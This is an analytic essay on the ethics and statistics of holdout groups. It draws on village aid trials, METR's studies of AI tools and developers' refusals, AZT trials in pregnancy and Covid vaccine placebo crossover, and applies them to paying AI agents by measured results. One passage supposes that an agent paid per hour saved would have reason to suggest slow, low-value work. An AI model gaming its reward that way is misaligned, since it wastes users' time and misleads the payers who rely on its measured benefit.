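Suppose 482 villages qualify for a program and a charity has money for only 241. The other 241 will go without however the charity chooses. If it draws lots, the total benefit is therefore the same as under any other choice that would have helped equally needy people. This is the scarcity defense of a holdout, and it is a good one if two conditions hold.

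The first is that measuring the control group doesn't use up money that could have served it. Neil Buddy Shah, who ran IDinsight, told the Brookings audience that evaluation made up about 5% of the cost of a bond in East Africa, evidently the one for Village Enterprise. That would be about $270,000, enough to offer the program to about 900 more households, or 15 of the 241 control villages, so the scarcity was mostly real. The investors' profit of $730,165 would have covered another 42 villages, and one investor, the Delta Fund, would have accepted a smaller profit or none.

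The scarcity defense is much weaker in Rajasthan. The program cost about $12 per child per year, so serving all the control students for three years would have cost around $244,000. The partners did not disclose what the trial cost, but the panel's moderator remarked that such trials can cost about as much as the $270,000 invested. If this one did, and about half of the money went on measuring the control schools, that half could have paid for lessons in a little over half of them. Husain answered that the cost looks reasonable when spread over the 6,500 schools that later benefited. That may well be right, but it justifies the trial by what the charity learned and doesn't show that there was too little money to serve the control schools.

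The second condition is that the scarcity lasts as long as the holdout. Village Enterprise began serving its first villages in 2018, and the paired control villages had to go without until the survey in 2021. If a new donor had appeared in 2019, the charity would have had to spend the money elsewhere to protect the comparison. Other poor villages would have benefited, so the total benefit might not have been smaller, but the villages not chosen in the first draw would have been excluded from the next one too.

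For AI assistance, the defense depends on the cost of serving one more person. Suppose a payer has $9,000 a month, 1,000 people want an agent, and the agent is worth $20 a month to each of them. If serving each user takes $10 a month of a nurse's time, the payer can serve only 900, and the other 100 can be the holdout at no extra loss. If it takes only 10 cents a month of computing, the payer can serve everyone for $100. Leaving out 100 people then saves the payer $10 a month and costs those people $2,000 a month in lost value.

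Some shortages are outside the seller's control, such as too few devices in Sierra Leone's classrooms or too few clinic staff to act on an agent's warnings. Others result from the seller's price. A school that can afford only 900 licenses faces real scarcity, even though the company selling them could supply another 100 for very little. If that company is paid by results and wants a holdout, it can't justify the holdout with a shortage that its own price created.

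### Policy equipoise

The philosopher Douglas MacKay proposed a counterpart to clinical equipoise for trials of public policy. Under his principle of policy equipoise, researchers compare what each group receives with the best proven policy that is morally and practically attainable and sustainable. For each group, experts must either know that its option is better than that policy or reasonably disagree about whether it is.

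The result depends heavily on what counts as attainable. After the 2014 trial, experts had good reason to think that Ugandan villages were better off with Village Enterprise's program than without it. Leaving the control villages out therefore satisfies the principle only if the program was unattainable for them. The charity could not have afforded it, but the British and American governments could have found another $4 million. A fair test is what the funders would have done without a trial. The trial deprived people of that money if the funders left it unspent to keep villages for comparison, but not if they would have spent it on something equally useful.

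MacKay later argued with Emma Cohn that random assignment can sometimes be fair without equipoise, including in some cases of scarcity. The economists Edward Asiedu, Dean Karlan and colleagues similarly ask researchers who lack equipoise to show that the program is scarce and that the people in the study have equal claims to it.

Equal claims to help are hard to establish. Village Enterprise gave the poorest household on its list the same chance as the 70th poorest, though many people would say the poorest had a stronger claim. But consumption generally rose more in households that were slightly better off at the start. Choosing by need would therefore have picked different people than choosing by expected benefit, and a lottery among people who are all very poor is a reasonable compromise. Claims could differ much more for an AI agent that reminds people to take their medicine, and someone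 who lives alone and often forgets should probably get the agent without a draw.

### Waiting lists, phased rollout and rotation

A payer can also share the loss among more people by limiting how long each goes without assistance. On a waiting list, the holdout group gets it after a fixed period. In a phased rollout, groups start receiving it one after another in random order. In a rotating holdout, people take turns going without it.

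Suppose 600 people could use an agent that gives each of them one point of welfare per quarter. All four designs below withhold 600 points over a year:

| Design | Without the agent in each quarter | Most that one person loses | Holdout in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent holdout | 150, 150, 150, 150 | 4 points | 150 people who never had it |
| Waiting list | 300, 300, 0, 0 | 2 points | none |
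| Phased rollout | 300, 200, 100, 0 | 3 points | none |
| Rotating holdout | 150, 150, 150, 150 | 1 point | 150 people who had it earlier |

The waiting list gives the largest comparison group in the first half of the year and none in the second. A payer could keep using the early estimate, but would not notice if the agent got worse. The phased rollout provides a baseline that lasts longer but shrinks each quarter and then disappears. This can be enough for a short-term question. Cotton, Nordstrom and colleagues used the staggered start of a project in Zimbabwe to show that community discussions raised enrollment and math performance in the following year (*Can Discussions about Girls’ Education Improve Academic Outcomes*). But Barker and colleagues could not have found what they did in Ethiopia if the control households had joined the program after two years.

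Rotation shares the loss most evenly and keeps a baseline in every quarter, but lasting benefits distort that baseline, as they would with home energy reports. If half the benefit lasts through a quarter without the agent, the holdout is only half a point behind from the second quarter on. The holdout's members lose less than the table shows, and the payer sees only half of what the agent contributes. Rotation would be useless for a business grant, because recipients can't give the grant back for a year.

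Village Enterprise could have tried a phased rollout, since it served its villages in seven groups over three years. Villages due to start in 2020 could have been the controls for those that started in 2018. Just as many villages would have gone without the program in the end, but staff would not have had to assess people who were never going to get anything, and they could have told every village when its turn would come. However, no controls would have remained by early 2020, just before lockdowns closed markets in both countries, so the funders could not have separated the program's effect from the pandemic's.

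MacKay and Cohn reject the common claim that phasing in a program makes it fair to allocate a superior option at random. They have a point in this example, because the person who joins last loses three points only because of the draw. But a short wait with a known end is easier to accept than one that never ends, especially for people who would otherwise not know whether help was coming.

### Protecting control villages from the payee

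A charity that is paid according to the gap between treatment and control groups gains if the control group does worse. Village Enterprise's contract limited this risk. IDinsight assigned villages by lottery after the charity had listed the eligible households, so the charity could not steer weaker villages into the control group. IDinsight also excluded villages that shared a water source, and in Kenya those that shared a trading center, so new businesses were less likely to take customers from control households. The survey was independent of the charity, and the evaluators registered their analysis method in advance.

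Two other features also reduced the charity's incentive to harm control households, perhaps by accident. The treated and control groups were the same size, so making a control household a dollar poorer would have raised the measured gain no more than making a treated household a dollar richer. With a small holdout group, it would raise the gain more. The cap also meant that once the measured gain passed $1.70 a month, making control households poorer would have earned the charity nothing more.

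None of this could hide the control villages from the charity, because its staff had assessed them in person. An AI agent, however, can be kept from knowing who is in its holdout. Neglect is harder to prevent than deliberate harm. If a payee already provides some other service to the holdout, the contract should require the payee to maintain that service at the same level, and someone else should check that it does.

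The bond did lead to some neglect of people who were in neither the treatment nor the control group. About 70% of Village Enterprise's work was outside the contract, and one employee told FCDO's researchers that people in this core program "absolutely got much less attention" while mentors moved to the villages that counted for payment. Some mentors kept in touch with them only by phone. Comparing treatment and control villages could not reveal this loss, so a payer would also need to track how the payee's other clients fare.

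## Software developers who refused to work without AI

Software developers can refuse to work without AI, whereas villages in Kenya or India that lost the draw could do little about it. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, persuaded 16 developers to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without AI. When it began a larger trial in August 2025, a growing share of developers declined to take part, and some who joined kept part of their work out of the trial. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated how useful AI was.

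### When AI made the work slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid them $150 an hour either way.

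Developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the 19% figure doesn't describe current tools. The developers' misjudgment still matters to anyone thinking of paying an agent based on what its users report. Work that takes 100 hours without AI would have taken these developers 119 hours with it. If they thought AI had cut the time by 20%, they must have believed the work would otherwise have taken 149 hours, and so credited AI with saving 30 hours when it had added 19.

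Measured in time alone, withholding AI benefited the developers in this trial. The 110 tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI took about two hours each, and doing them with AI would have taken roughly 40 hours longer in total.

### The second trial

METR (2026) recruited 57 developers for the second trial, including 10 from the first, and randomized more than 800 tasks in the same way. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out programming tasks largely on their own.

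| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR was more worried that a growing number of developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

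Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

Fifty-seven developers took part when METR tried to repeat its study, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* went too far in reporting that METR could not repeat it. Reluctance to work without AI also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

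### How refusals lower the estimate

Suppose 100 developers each have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. For 60 of the developers, AI cuts the time for every task by 5%. For the other 40, it cuts the time by 85% on four tasks and by 10% on the remaining six, an average of 40%. The true average saving for all 100 developers is 19%.

Now suppose 30 of the 40 developers who gain most decline to join, and the other ten hold back the four tasks on which AI helps them most:

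| Tasks in the trial | Number | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,000 | 19% |
| After 30 developers decline | 700 | 10% |
| After the other ten hold back tasks | 660 | 5.5% |

Random assignment works perfectly here, and the trial correctly measures the saving on the 660 tasks it includes. But those tasks are the wrong ones for estimating the benefit to everyone. Recruiting more developers with the same habits would make the 5.5% estimate more precise, but it would not fix this problem.

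The bias in METR's trial may be smaller than in this example. METR notes that refusals seem to involve only a minority of developers and tasks. But those are probably the developers and tasks for which AI matters most.

If a payer offered $20 for each hour saved, the agent's company should earn $38,000 for the 1,900 hours the agent saves. If the payment were based on the trial, the company would get about $10,900. The people the agent works for may lose more than the company does. If running the agent costs $15,000, the company will withdraw it, even though the benefit is worth far more. The 40 developers who gain most would then lose 1,600 of the 1,900 saved hours.

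The contract also gives the company little reason to improve the agent where people need it most. If the agent became so useful that the last ten of those developers also refused the trial, the measured saving would drop to 5%, and the company would earn less even though its product had improved.

A payer can at least gauge how much is missing by asking people to forecast how long the tasks they hold back would take with and without AI, as METR's developers did for every task they submitted. Judging by the first trial, these forecasts would be poor estimates of the time saved. But if people expected to save far more time on the held-back tasks than on the ones they submitted, the trial's estimate would probably be too low.

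### Whether refusing shows a real loss

The first trial gives good reason to doubt that everyone who refuses to give up AI would be worse off without it. The developers in that trial used AI for many hours and were still wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. People in the second trial could have made the same mistake, though they were using better tools, and METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026.

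Speed is only part of welfare, however. Becker and colleagues found that after their trial ended, 69% of developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor most of them had used during it. Some said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. A developer who finishes later but less tired may be better off, yet would count as harmed under a contract that measures only hours.

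Survey answers also suggest that going without AI would be a loss to workers. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. For someone earning $10,000 a month, that is $2,900, or about $18 for each hour of a 160-hour month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical, an AI model had estimated the salaries, and some people offered more than their entire pay. Employees may also undervalue the tools, because much of the benefit goes to their employers. METR suggests that a future survey actually take AI away from some respondents for a month.

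Part of the loss may come from having used AI before. Becker and colleagues mention that people's skills without AI may fade as they rely on it. Suppose a developer would need 10 hours for a task if they had never used AI, but after a year with an agent needs 8 hours with it and 12 without it. A trial at that point would find that the agent saves 33% of the time, but the saving is only 20% compared with never having had it. Researchers should count the extra hardship of going without the agent when deciding whether to hold the person out, because it is real. But a payer shouldn't reward the agent's company for it, because the company would then profit from making people dependent.

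Researchers still have no right to overrule a refusal. People are entitled to decline a trial even for a mistaken reason, and someone who hates working without AI doesn't have to prove that AI makes them faster. Refusals make the estimate worse, but they also protect people whose losses researchers can't see.

### Paying people to go without

Payment can be fair compensation for this loss. The holdout's results mostly benefit the people paying for it and later users, so it makes sense for them to bear the cost. The developers in METR's study were experienced professionals who could refuse without losing their jobs, and going without AI took them more time and effort but didn't harm their health.

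Hourly pay has the advantage of rising with the time lost. On the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it, a developer who values free time at $100 an hour loses $1,800 by working the 18 extra hours. METR would have paid an extra $2,700 for those hours at $150 an hour, which more than covers the loss, but only $900 at $50 an hour. A lower rate therefore deters developers most from the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and losing those tasks would harm the estimate most.

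Fewer hours at a higher rate would probably have been a better choice. The first trial took about 490 hours of work, which would have cost about $74,000 at $150 an hour. The same money pays for three times as many hours at $50, but the extra data reduces only the noise, not the bias.

Money becomes pressure when people accept it because they can't afford to refuse. A poor patient who needs $500 for rent might accept that amount to give up an agent that manages their insulin. Offering $2,000 would make refusing harder without making it safer to go without the agent. Before discussing payment, researchers should decide whether the loss is small enough to ask of anyone, as it clearly is when developers go without AI for a few programming tasks.

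Payment can also distort the baseline if the contract measures overall welfare. If only the holdout gets $500, its members may be less stressed that month, which would make the agent look less useful. METR avoided this by paying the same rate with and without AI. The cost of these trials is likely to rise anyway, because the gap between how long tasks take without AI and with it keeps growing.

### Disliking experiments, or disliking one option

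Some people may object to being part of any experiment. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) argued that people often approve of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapprove of randomly assigning the two to find out which is better. Collins, in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, quotes their summary of 16 studies with 5,873 participants, which reports this disapproval even when people had no reason to prefer A to B.

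In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dessert containing either one is a problem for 30% of them. A random choice between the two desserts is a problem for 60%, even if nobody minds random choices. The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least. Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues approximated this comparison by pairing answers from different people. They reanalyzed seven of the nine scenarios and found that the aversion disappeared, with an average rating of 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the less acceptable policy.

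Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded with five preregistered studies, reported in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, in which the same people judged both the policies and the experiment. They concluded that some people object to an experiment while approving of both things it compares. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) report in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that a team led by Mazar reproduced the original effect exactly, but judged from six altered versions that it was not general or robust. Bas and colleagues argue that the altered versions changed too much to support that conclusion. The effect seems real in some scenarios, but nobody has established how common it is.

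Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation fits METR's developers better. One developer wanted to help provide new data but said, "I really like using AI!" The developers disliked one of the two options, working without AI, and that is enough to explain a refusal even if they had no general dislike of experiments.

The difference affects what a payer should do about refusals. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests admitting to patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking them to help find out. That may persuade someone who dislikes being experimented on but has no strong preference, though it won't persuade a developer who is already sure which option is better. For such developers, the payer has to make the option they don't want less bad, for example by comparing the agent with an older version or by keeping the period without the agent short.

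### Holding out tasks or people

METR randomized tasks, so every developer had AI for some of them. This spreads the loss of AI across developers and cancels out differences between them, since each developer's tasks without AI are compared with the same person's tasks with it. The alternative is to randomize developers, so that each uses AI for everything or nothing. Developers would then have no reason to keep particular tasks out of the trial, but METR expects more of them would refuse to join.

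Randomizing developers instead of tasks also requires a larger trial. In METR's second trial, 57 developers did about 14 tasks each. Suppose the variance in average task time between developers is a quarter of the variance among one developer's own tasks, and that AI helps everyone equally. Randomizing developers would then require 4.5 times as many people (1 + 14 × ¼) for the same precision. About 1,800 tasks would be done without AI instead of 400, and developers in the holdout would lose it for everything they did.

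Even so, holding out people may be the better way to measure what an agent is worth, because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four changing code. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI halves the time for code changes, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight code changes a day instead of four of each.

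| What the trial compares | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| Time for the new tasks | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |
| Value of a day's work | 4 units | 5.7 units | 41% |

The last row assumes that the day's value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes. A trial that randomizes the old tasks understates the gain because it leaves out the engineer's freedom to do more of the work that AI speeds up, while a trial of the new tasks overstates it because nobody would have made some of those code changes without AI. If AI cuts the time for each code change from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new tasks and 124% in the day's value.

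METR thinks its trials used a mixture of old and new tasks, so the choice of tasks could have pushed the estimate up while refusals pushed it down. An agent rewarded for the hours saved on each task would have a reason to suggest work that is slow by hand but of little value, such as an elaborate dashboard for data nobody needs to watch. Comparing everything each person achieves, rather than individual tasks, avoids this problem if someone can measure the value of their work.

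A developer in the holdout group may still reuse code that a teammate's AI wrote. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization to match how such effects spread, which for a close-knit team means holding out the whole team.

### Controls who can open a chatbot

People who agree to go without AI may still use it. Becker and colleagues found AI use in 3 of 54 screen recordings of tasks where METR had forbidden it, and at least one of these cases was apparently an accident. Developers also did not use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Permission therefore raised the share of tasks done with AI by about 78 percentage points, from 6% to 84%. If permission affected completion time only through AI use, the 19% slowdown implies a slowdown of about 24% on the tasks where developers used AI because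 they were allowed to.

The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested blocking AI websites, lending participants restricted laptops or rewarding them for keeping to the rules. They also suggested an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their data.

An amnesty helps researchers find out how much contamination there was, but excluding those who confess can bring back the bias from refusals. Those who break the rules are likely to be the people who find working without AI hardest. Excluding them will make the holdout look more capable than it should and the agent look less useful. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group and correct for the difference in use, as in the calculation above.

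A payer can avoid much of the problem by withholding only the product it is paying for. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that any control group has some technology available, and that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. METR wanted to measure the effect of AI in general, so it had to forbid nearly all AI. A payer under contract with one agent's company needs to measure only what that agent adds. If a ten-hour task takes eight hours with a free chatbot and seven with the agent, the company has earned payment for one hour. Holdout members should be free to use the chatbot, because they would have used it anyway. They then give up one hour instead of three, so fewer will refuse.

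### METR's estimates since February 2026

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. Since the second trial, most of its published estimates have come from methods that don't withhold AI from anyone.

In a note on records of work with coding agents, METR (2026) treats the time saved as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people wouldn't have done some of the tasks by hand. A trial weakened by refusals probably gives a lower limit, but the two limits can be far apart. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported the smallest increases.

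Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming each line was worth as much as before. Other METR staff disagree, and there is no group working without AI against which to check the estimate.

In November, METR published a larger study based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. In informal polls, staff said the latest model let them work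 up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence.

The baseline for this estimate is Anthropic's earlier pace. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration would have happened without AI, as most of the Camden patients' recovery did.

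## When to stop withholding: zidovudine in pregnancy and Covid-19 vaccines

A trial that was fair when it began can become unfair once its results are clear. In 1994 American and French researchers stopped giving placebos to pregnant women with HIV, because zidovudine had cut the infection rate among babies by two thirds. In late 2020 the companies testing Covid-19 vaccines had to decide how long volunteers should stay on placebo after the trials showed the vaccines were about 95% effective. A holdout that sets an AI agent's pay keeps raising the same problem, because the payer always needs another baseline.

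### Trial 076

According to CDC's *Zidovudine for the Prevention of HIV Transmission from Mother to Infant*, about 7,000 babies a year were born to women with HIV in the United States in the early 1990s, and 1,000 to 2,000 of them were infected. Trial 076 began in April 1991 to test whether zidovudine (AZT) could prevent these infections. Half of the women took it five times a day during pregnancy and by drip during labor, and their babies took it for six weeks. The other half and their babies got placebos on the same schedule.

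The first analysis of whether the drug worked used data up to 20 December 1993. *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1* (1994) reports that 40 of 183 babies in the placebo group were infected, compared with 13 of 180 in the zidovudine group. Some of the babies were still very young, so the researchers also estimated the infection rates at 18 months, which were 25.5% with placebo and 8.3% with zidovudine.

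An independent monitoring board reviewed these results on 17 February 1994. It recommended ending enrollment and immediately offering zidovudine to women who had not yet given birth and to babies under six weeks old. The US institute that ran the trial agreed and announced the results four days later.

If the babies in the placebo group had been infected at the same rate as those in the zidovudine group, about 27 of them would have avoided an infection that was then usually fatal. The trial had enrolled 477 of a planned 748 women, according to BioWorld. Enrolling the other 271 would have put about 135 more women on placebo and probably caused about 20 more infections.

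Stopping left some questions open. NIAID's *Clinical Alert* (1994) warned doctors that the trial had produced no information on late effects in children, most of whom would never have caught HIV even without the drug. But the researchers could keep following the children without keeping anyone on placebo.

### Why a monitoring board needs a high bar

A board that checks results repeatedly is more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real effect, because the estimate fluctuates as data come in and each check is another opportunity to see it at an extreme. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and the board will stop the trial if the difference between the groups is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. It will wrongly stop 5% of the time with one check, 8% with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five, and 19% with ten.

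The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a common solution, sets a very high bar at first and lowers it as data accumulate. Let Z be the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and t the share of the planned data that has arrived. With five checks, the board stops if

*Z ≥ 2.04 / √t*

in either direction. The chance of a false alarm over the whole trial is then 5%. The last column of this table assumes that the trial has 80% power to detect the true benefit.

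| Share of data | Z needed to stop | Equivalent p-value | Smallest estimate that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 3.6 times the true benefit |
| 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 1.8 times |
| 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 | 0.9 times |
| 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 | 0.7 times |

The early checks make the final test only slightly stricter, raising its threshold from 1.96 to 2.04. Trial 076 had a Z of 4.03 with roughly half of its planned data. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary with one check at the halfway point would have required 2.80, so the board had little reason to worry about a false positive.

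The last column also shows why trials that stop early tend to overestimate the benefit. With 40% of the data, the estimate is noisy, and a trial can stop only if the estimate is at least 1.8 times the truth. About 7% of such trials would get an estimate that high by chance. The treatment works in all of them, but a payer who used their results to set a price would pay at least 1.8 times what the benefit was worth.

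The exaggeration seems to have been small in trial 076. *A Trial of Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission* (Lallemant, Jourdain and colleagues, 2000) cites later data that put the infection rates at 22.6% without zidovudine and 7.6% with it. The difference had fallen from 17 percentage points to 15, but zidovudine still prevented about two thirds of infections.

### Placebos after a treatment had worked

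The 076 regimen cost about $800 per woman and required a drip during labor, so most poor countries couldn't use it. Researchers therefore tested shorter and cheaper courses there, usually against placebo. *Clinical trials in developing countries* (1998) reports that the US government funded at least nine of these trials.

In September 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the placebo trials unethical. Angell (1997) supported them in an editorial, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She argued that researchers may use a placebo only when no effective treatment is known, and that they are responsible for everyone in a trial, including the control group. When the trials' sponsors pointed out that women in these countries would not have received zidovudine anyway, Angell replied that defenders of the Tuskegee study had made the same excuse.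 In that study, US government researchers followed 412 poor Black men with syphilis and left them untreated long after penicillin was available.

In *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997), the heads of the two US agencies behind the HIV trials rejected the comparison. They argued that nobody had shown the 076 regimen to work in these settings, that the countries could not afford it, and that a placebo group would show most clearly whether a short course was safe and effective there.

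The results support the last point. In Bangkok, a $50 short course reduced the infection rate from 18.6% in the placebo group to 9.2%. CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* reports that 24.2% of babies of untreated women had been infected at the same hospitals a few years earlier. Had the trial used that earlier rate in place of a placebo group, a useless course could have appeared to prevent nearly a quarter of infections. The same error was possible in another trial, PETRA, where 15.7% of babies were infected when their mothers took the drugs only during labor. The rate in PETRA's own placebo group was almost the same, at 16.5%, but a comparison with the 25.5% in trial 076's placebo group would have made the drugs look effective.

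Lurie, Wolfe and Angell thought comparing short courses of zidovudine with the long one would be ethical and informative. Lallemant and colleagues ran such a trial with 1,437 women in Thailand, and every group received some zidovudine. At the first interim analysis, 10.5% of babies on the shortest course were infected with HIV, compared with 4.1% on the longest, and the researchers stopped using the shortest course.

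This design also harmed babies, since the shortest course led to about 15 more infections among 229 babies than the longest would have. If the 076 regimen would have prevented two thirds of infections in Bangkok as well, about 25 of the 198 babies in the placebo group there were infected because they went without it. The placebo trial was not obviously faster, since both trials took about 21 months from first enrollment to the first published or actionable result.

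But the two trials answered different questions. A health ministry that could afford the long course needed to know how much worse a short one was. A ministry that could afford only $50 per woman needed to know whether the short course was better than nothing, and Lallemant's trial could not show that without a baseline from another source. About 20,000 women with HIV gave birth in Thailand each year, so giving all of them the Bangkok course would have prevented roughly 1,900 infections a year. That is a strong reason to find out whether the course worked, but it doesn't settle whether the researchers were justified in asking 199 women to take a placebo.

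The Bangkok results greatly weakened the argument for placebo everywhere. In February 1998 the CDC stopped enrolling women in the placebo group of a similar trial in Côte d'Ivoire and offered the short course to all participants. Most women there breastfed, which can also transmit HIV, so the researchers kept following the babies to find out how much of the benefit would last.

### What a control group is owed

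Angell wanted control groups to get the best treatment known anywhere, while the trials' sponsors took as their standard what participants would have received without a trial. Baruch Brody (2002), in *Ethical issues in clinical trials in developing countries*, rejected both standards. (Howard Brody, who criticized equipoise with Franklin Miller, is a different person.) Suppose a rich country denies a drug to a persecuted minority, and researchers recruit their placebo group from that minority. These people should have received the drug, even though they would not have received it without the trial. Brody concluded that researchers must not deny participants any treatment they *should* otherwise get, given the country's real resources.

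By that standard, Brody thought the short-course trials were probably just, although donated drugs may have weakened the case for the one in Bangkok. He also thought similar trials would be harder to justify later, since researchers had shown that cheap courses worked. He suggested guaranteeing participants any successful treatment in future pregnancies. This would partly compensate the women who took the placebo, though it could not help the babies already infected.

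The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, has changed several times since. According to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 2000 revision allowed placebos only where no proven treatment existed. Later revisions added an exception, which remains in the current 2024 text. Researchers must now compare a new treatment with the best proven one unless none exists or there are compelling scientific reasons not to. In the second case, going without the best proven treatment must not expose participants to any additional risk of serious or irreversible harm.

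HIV infection is serious and irreversible, so a literal reading would rule out another Bangkok trial. The exception makes no allowance for poverty, although people could argue about whether a regimen that a country can't deliver counts as its best proven treatment. The Declaration also requires researchers to reconsider a study once its outcome is conclusively proven, and to arrange beforehand for participants to get a treatment that turns out to help them.

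The baseline for paying an AI agent is how people would have fared without it, but the holdout may be owed something better. Suppose an agent manages blood pressure for people whose local clinic often forgets to call them back. Those missed calls are part of the true baseline, but a payer who knows about them and can cheaply fix the problem should do so for the holdout as well. The agent's measured benefit will then be smaller than its benefit to principals whose clinics still forget. The payer can estimate the value of the calls separately and add it back, as in the two-step comparison of AI tutors, or accept that it will pay the agent somewhat too little.

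### Vaccinating the placebo group

In late 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech reported 162 cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group of their vaccine trial and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented 95% of cases. Moderna reported 185 cases in its placebo group and 11 in its vaccine group, which meant its vaccine had prevented 94% of cases.

There were good reasons to keep the placebo groups. The results covered only a few months, and immunity to related viruses can fade within six months to two years. Researchers also worried that a vaccine could eventually make the disease worse in some people, as a dengue vaccine had. Follmann, Fintzi and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover* that the US drug regulator favored continuing the original groups without telling participants which group they were in.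 Vaccine was also scarce at first, so a healthy young volunteer might have had to wait for it anyway.

On the other side, the trials planned to follow people for one to two years, and *Vaccine trials during a pandemic* describes serious illness in such large placebo groups as statistically inevitable, though the volunteers had taken risks to show that the vaccine worked. Many volunteers would have left once the public could get the vaccine, since anyone who suspected they were on placebo could leave and get it, and the people most at risk had the most reason to go. According to *The ethics of clinical research in the era of COVID-19*, Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen had agreed to tell placebo recipients which group they were in if they became eligible for an authorized vaccine and chose to leave.

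Follmann and colleagues proposed a blinded crossover. Everyone comes back for a second set of injections, and the placebo group gets the vaccine while the vaccine group gets placebo. Nobody knows which they got first, so the two groups should keep behaving alike. After the crossover, the trial compares early with late vaccination. If protection fades, people who got the vaccine first will start to fall ill more often than those who got it recently.

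With one more assumption, the researchers can also work out how many cases an unvaccinated group would have had. Follmann, Fintzi and colleagues, in *A Deferred-Vaccination Design to Assess Durability of COVID-19 Vaccine Effect* (2021), give an example with two equal groups:

| | Before crossover | After, protection lasts | After, protection fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, vaccinated first | 25 | 41 | 53 |
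| Cases, placebo first | 125 | 39 | 9 |
| Inferred cases with no vaccine | – | 195 | 45 |
| Efficacy in those vaccinated first | 80% | 79% | −18% |

Before the crossover, unvaccinated people had five times as many cases as newly vaccinated people. If new vaccinations still work as well, the 39 cases among people vaccinated after the crossover imply that 195 would have occurred without the vaccine. The people vaccinated first had 41, so their earlier vaccination was still preventing 79% of cases. The calculation works whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking, because both groups face the same epidemic.

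The inferred baseline is less precise than a real one. In the last column, the 95% confidence interval runs from −209% to 51%, so the vaccine might be doing a lot of harm or preventing half of cases. Follmann and colleagues found that the design could detect fading protection almost as well as a continuing placebo group, but was much worse at detecting late harm in a small subgroup. The design also can't measure efficacy against a variant that appears only after the crossover, because nobody knows how well a fresh vaccination works against it.

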